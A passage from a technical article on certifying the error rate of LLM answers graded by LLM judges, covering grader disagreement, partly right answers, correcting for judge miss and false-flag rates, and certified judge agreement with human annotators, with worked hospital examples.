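| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.4% → 15.6% | 37.2% → 18.8% | 28.9% → 26.6% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval cuts errors by about a quarter when the similarity model grades the answers, but more than doubles them when the judge does. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal. With a 15% target, an operator would want the system to answer from memory if they trusted the judge, and to retrieve documents if they trusted the similarity model. The figures alone can't show which grader is more accurate.

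Jia and colleagues also ran their calibration with the other two graders, and the test error stayed under control each time. This is expected from the proof, because the same grader labelled both the calibration and the test questions. For the same reason, repeated splits can't reveal a bad grader. The main experiments by Badshah and colleagues have this problem, because a 7-billion-parameter model produces the "ground truth" by comparing each answer with the reference. The mean error stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and dataset, but an error there means that one model's verdict differed from another's.

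### Answers that are partly right

Graders disagree partly about what should count as an error. Jia and colleagues had their judge label each answer "correct", "partial" or "incorrect", and counted "partial" as correct. Their prompt defines a partial answer as one that contains some correct information but is incomplete or partly wrong. Counting such answers as correct may be acceptable in a quiz, but an answer with the right drug and the wrong dose would also be counted as correct.

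Suppose the hospital's system gives 200 answers, of which six are plainly wrong and ten are partly right. With a 10% target and δ = 0.05, the test allows at most 12 errors. The rule passes if partly right answers count as correct and fails if they count as wrong. The hospital has to decide how to count them before grading. A partly right answer that could do harm should count as an error.

Underspecified questions are harder to handle. If a nurse asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, competent graders may disagree about whether any single figure is right. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such cases remain ambiguous and that their guarantee is relative to the chosen criterion.

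### From labelled errors to real ones

Once the hospital has defined an error, it can ask how often the grader gets it wrong. Suppose the grader misses a share β of the wrong answers and flags a share φ of the right ones. The rate of answers labelled wrong is then

q = R(1 − β) + (1 − R)φ.

Solving for the true selective risk gives

R = (q − φ) / (1 − β − φ),

provided β + φ is below 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

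A certificate at 10% shows that q is at most 10%. If β is 0.30 and φ is zero, R can be as high as 0.10/0.70 = 14.3%. To certify a true error rate of α, the operator should instead test the labels against the corrected target

α′ = φ + α(1 − β − φ).

| Errors missed (β) | Right answers flagged (φ) | Largest true risk if q is 10% or less | Corrected target for a true risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
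| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 14.3% | 7% |
| 10% | 2% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 5% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 16% |

False flags make the uncorrected test stricter, and their effect is large because most accepted answers are right. In the last row, even a system that never made a mistake would have 10% of its answers labelled wrong, so it would almost never pass the uncorrected test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern. With a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones, a model looks better than it is when its true accuracy is below 75% and worse when it is above. An imperfect grader may therefore prevent a good system from being certified. A lenient grader, which misses many errors and rarely flags a right answer, is the dangerous kind for certification.

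### What it costs to know the grader

The operator doesn't know β or φ and has to estimate them from answers that experts have also graded. Those estimates can be wrong by chance, so the operator has to reserve part of δ for that possibility.

The simplest valid method ignores φ, which is safe because false flags only raise q. Half of δ goes to an upper bound β_U on the share of errors missed, and the other half to an upper bound U on the rate of answers labelled wrong. The operator certifies the rule if U ≤ α(1 − β_U). If both bounds hold, then

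R(1 − β) ≤ q ≤ U ≤ α(1 − β_U) ≤ α(1 − β),

and so R ≤ α. The probability that either bound fails is at most δ. Using φ to relax the target would require a lower bound on it, and so a third share of δ.

Suppose experts have found 60 wrong answers among those the system accepted, and the judge missed six of them. At a level of 0.025, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on β is 20.5%. The corrected target is 7.95%, and at the remaining 0.025 the test requires at least 45 answers, none of them flagged, up from 29 with a perfect grader. The judge can easily label 16 more answers, but finding the 60 wrong ones takes a lot of expert work. If the selective risk is 5%, experts have to grade about 1,200 accepted answers to find them, and with that many expert grades the hospital could run the ordinary test without the judge.

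Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Noisy but Valid*. They use the same corrected target, estimate both rates on a small human-graded set, and account for the uncertainty in those estimates when testing a large judge-graded set. Assuming large samples, they also derive a condition for when this works better than using the human grades alone. For a true risk of 5% and a target of 10%, a judge that catches 90% of errors just meets the condition if it flags 2% of right answers. If it flags 5%, the hospital would do better to use only the human grades.

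Feng and colleagues' theorem allows the chance of a false certificate to exceed the stated level by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, although they describe their error control as a finite-sample guarantee. The excess could matter when errors are rare. Suppose the human-graded set has 100 answers, five of them wrong, and the judge catches all five. The formula then estimates β as zero and makes no allowance for uncertainty, although the exact 95% upper limit on β is 45%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a remedy.

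If a judge isn't good enough to grade the calibration set, people can grade it, and the judge may still be useful in the acceptance rule, as in the earlier comparison of scores for mathematics answers.

### Accepted errors are the hardest to catch

The formula requires β to be measured on accepted answers. A β measured on all the model's answers, or on another model's, may be much too low, because the errors that pass the acceptance rule are the confident ones, and the judge may make the same mistakes.

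Suppose 80% of a model's wrong answers are slips and 20% are common misconceptions. The judge misses 10% of the slips and 80% of the misconceptions, so β is 24% over all wrong answers. The acceptance rule also lets through 10% of the slips and 80% of the misconceptions, so two thirds of the accepted errors are misconceptions and β among accepted errors is about 57%. A hospital that used 24% to correct its target would test at 7.6%, and its certificate would allow a true risk of up to 17.5%.

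Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. In this example the verdict also depends on the kind of error, so the correction fails.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's reliability can vary between models, using 1 − β − φ, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On mathematics questions the gap was smaller, 0.52 against 0.40, and could have been chance. Because the correction divides by this number, a small error in a borrowed rate causes a large error in the result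 when the judge is weak. In one comparison, borrowed rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

Badshah and colleagues' results also depend heavily on which model's answers the judge assesses. With a 10% target on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the 14-billion-parameter judge could give verdicts on 89% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers but only 4% of a 70-billion-parameter model's.

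*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge's error rates vary by grouping answers according to the judge's confidence and fitting separate rates in each group. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. But the method accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, so it improves the estimate without providing a certificate. The safest way to get a certificate is to have experts grade a random sample of the answers that this system accepts under this rule.

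### Certifying agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, certify the error rate of the judge itself. Their judge reads two responses to the same request and predicts which one people prefer, abstaining when its confidence is low. It makes an error when it disagrees with the majority of human annotators. They set the confidence threshold using the exact binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing.

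They measure confidence by prompting the judge several times, typically five, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaging the probabilities it assigns to each response. On one benchmark, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 22 to 10 percentage points. To save money, a small model judges first and passes doubtful cases to a larger one. With three judges, each gets δ/3 and is calibrated on the cases that earlier judges left undecided. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it meets the target if they all do.

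The printed proof applies a bound for a fixed threshold to a threshold chosen by a search. The fixed-sequence argument fills this gap. The proof also treats the first judge's threshold as fixed during the second judge's calibration, although both thresholds are chosen using the same labels. Separate labels for each judge would avoid this second problem.

The next table gives results for comparing summaries of online posts, with a 90% agreement target, δ = 0.1, 500 calibration examples and 1,000 random splits.

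| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold with observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges with the binomial test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

On conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 80% agreement, the three judges met the target on 90.5% of splits and covered 77.6% of comparisons, at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for every comparison. Replacing GPT-4 with a weaker model reduced coverage to 68.3%, but the share of splits that met the target stayed about the same. The target was also met on more than 90% of splits when the calibration and test responses came from different chatbots. This is more encouraging than Fiedler's result, though each side of the split pooled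 several chatbots, which could hide large differences between them.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't make the preferred responses true. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a user asks who "Nicola Tesla" is. One response is "A great electrical engineer", and the other is a paragraph that calls Tesla "she" throughout. The judge and every annotator chose the paragraph, so the certificate counts this as a success. The guidelines had told annotators to consider truthfulness and to look up anything they were unsure of. People also disagree among themselves. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on comparisons that the judges decided, and 82% did on those where the judges abstained.

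The same limit applies when a hospital uses a majority vote of its staff to label answers right or wrong. Suppose a judge is certified to disagree with the vote on at most 10% of the answers it assesses, and the vote is wrong on 15% of them. If the judge repeats all of the vote's mistakes and every disagreement is a new mistake, the judge is wrong on up to 25% of the answers. To find out how often the vote is wrong, the hospital needs people to check a sample of the answers against the drug guidelines or the patient's record.
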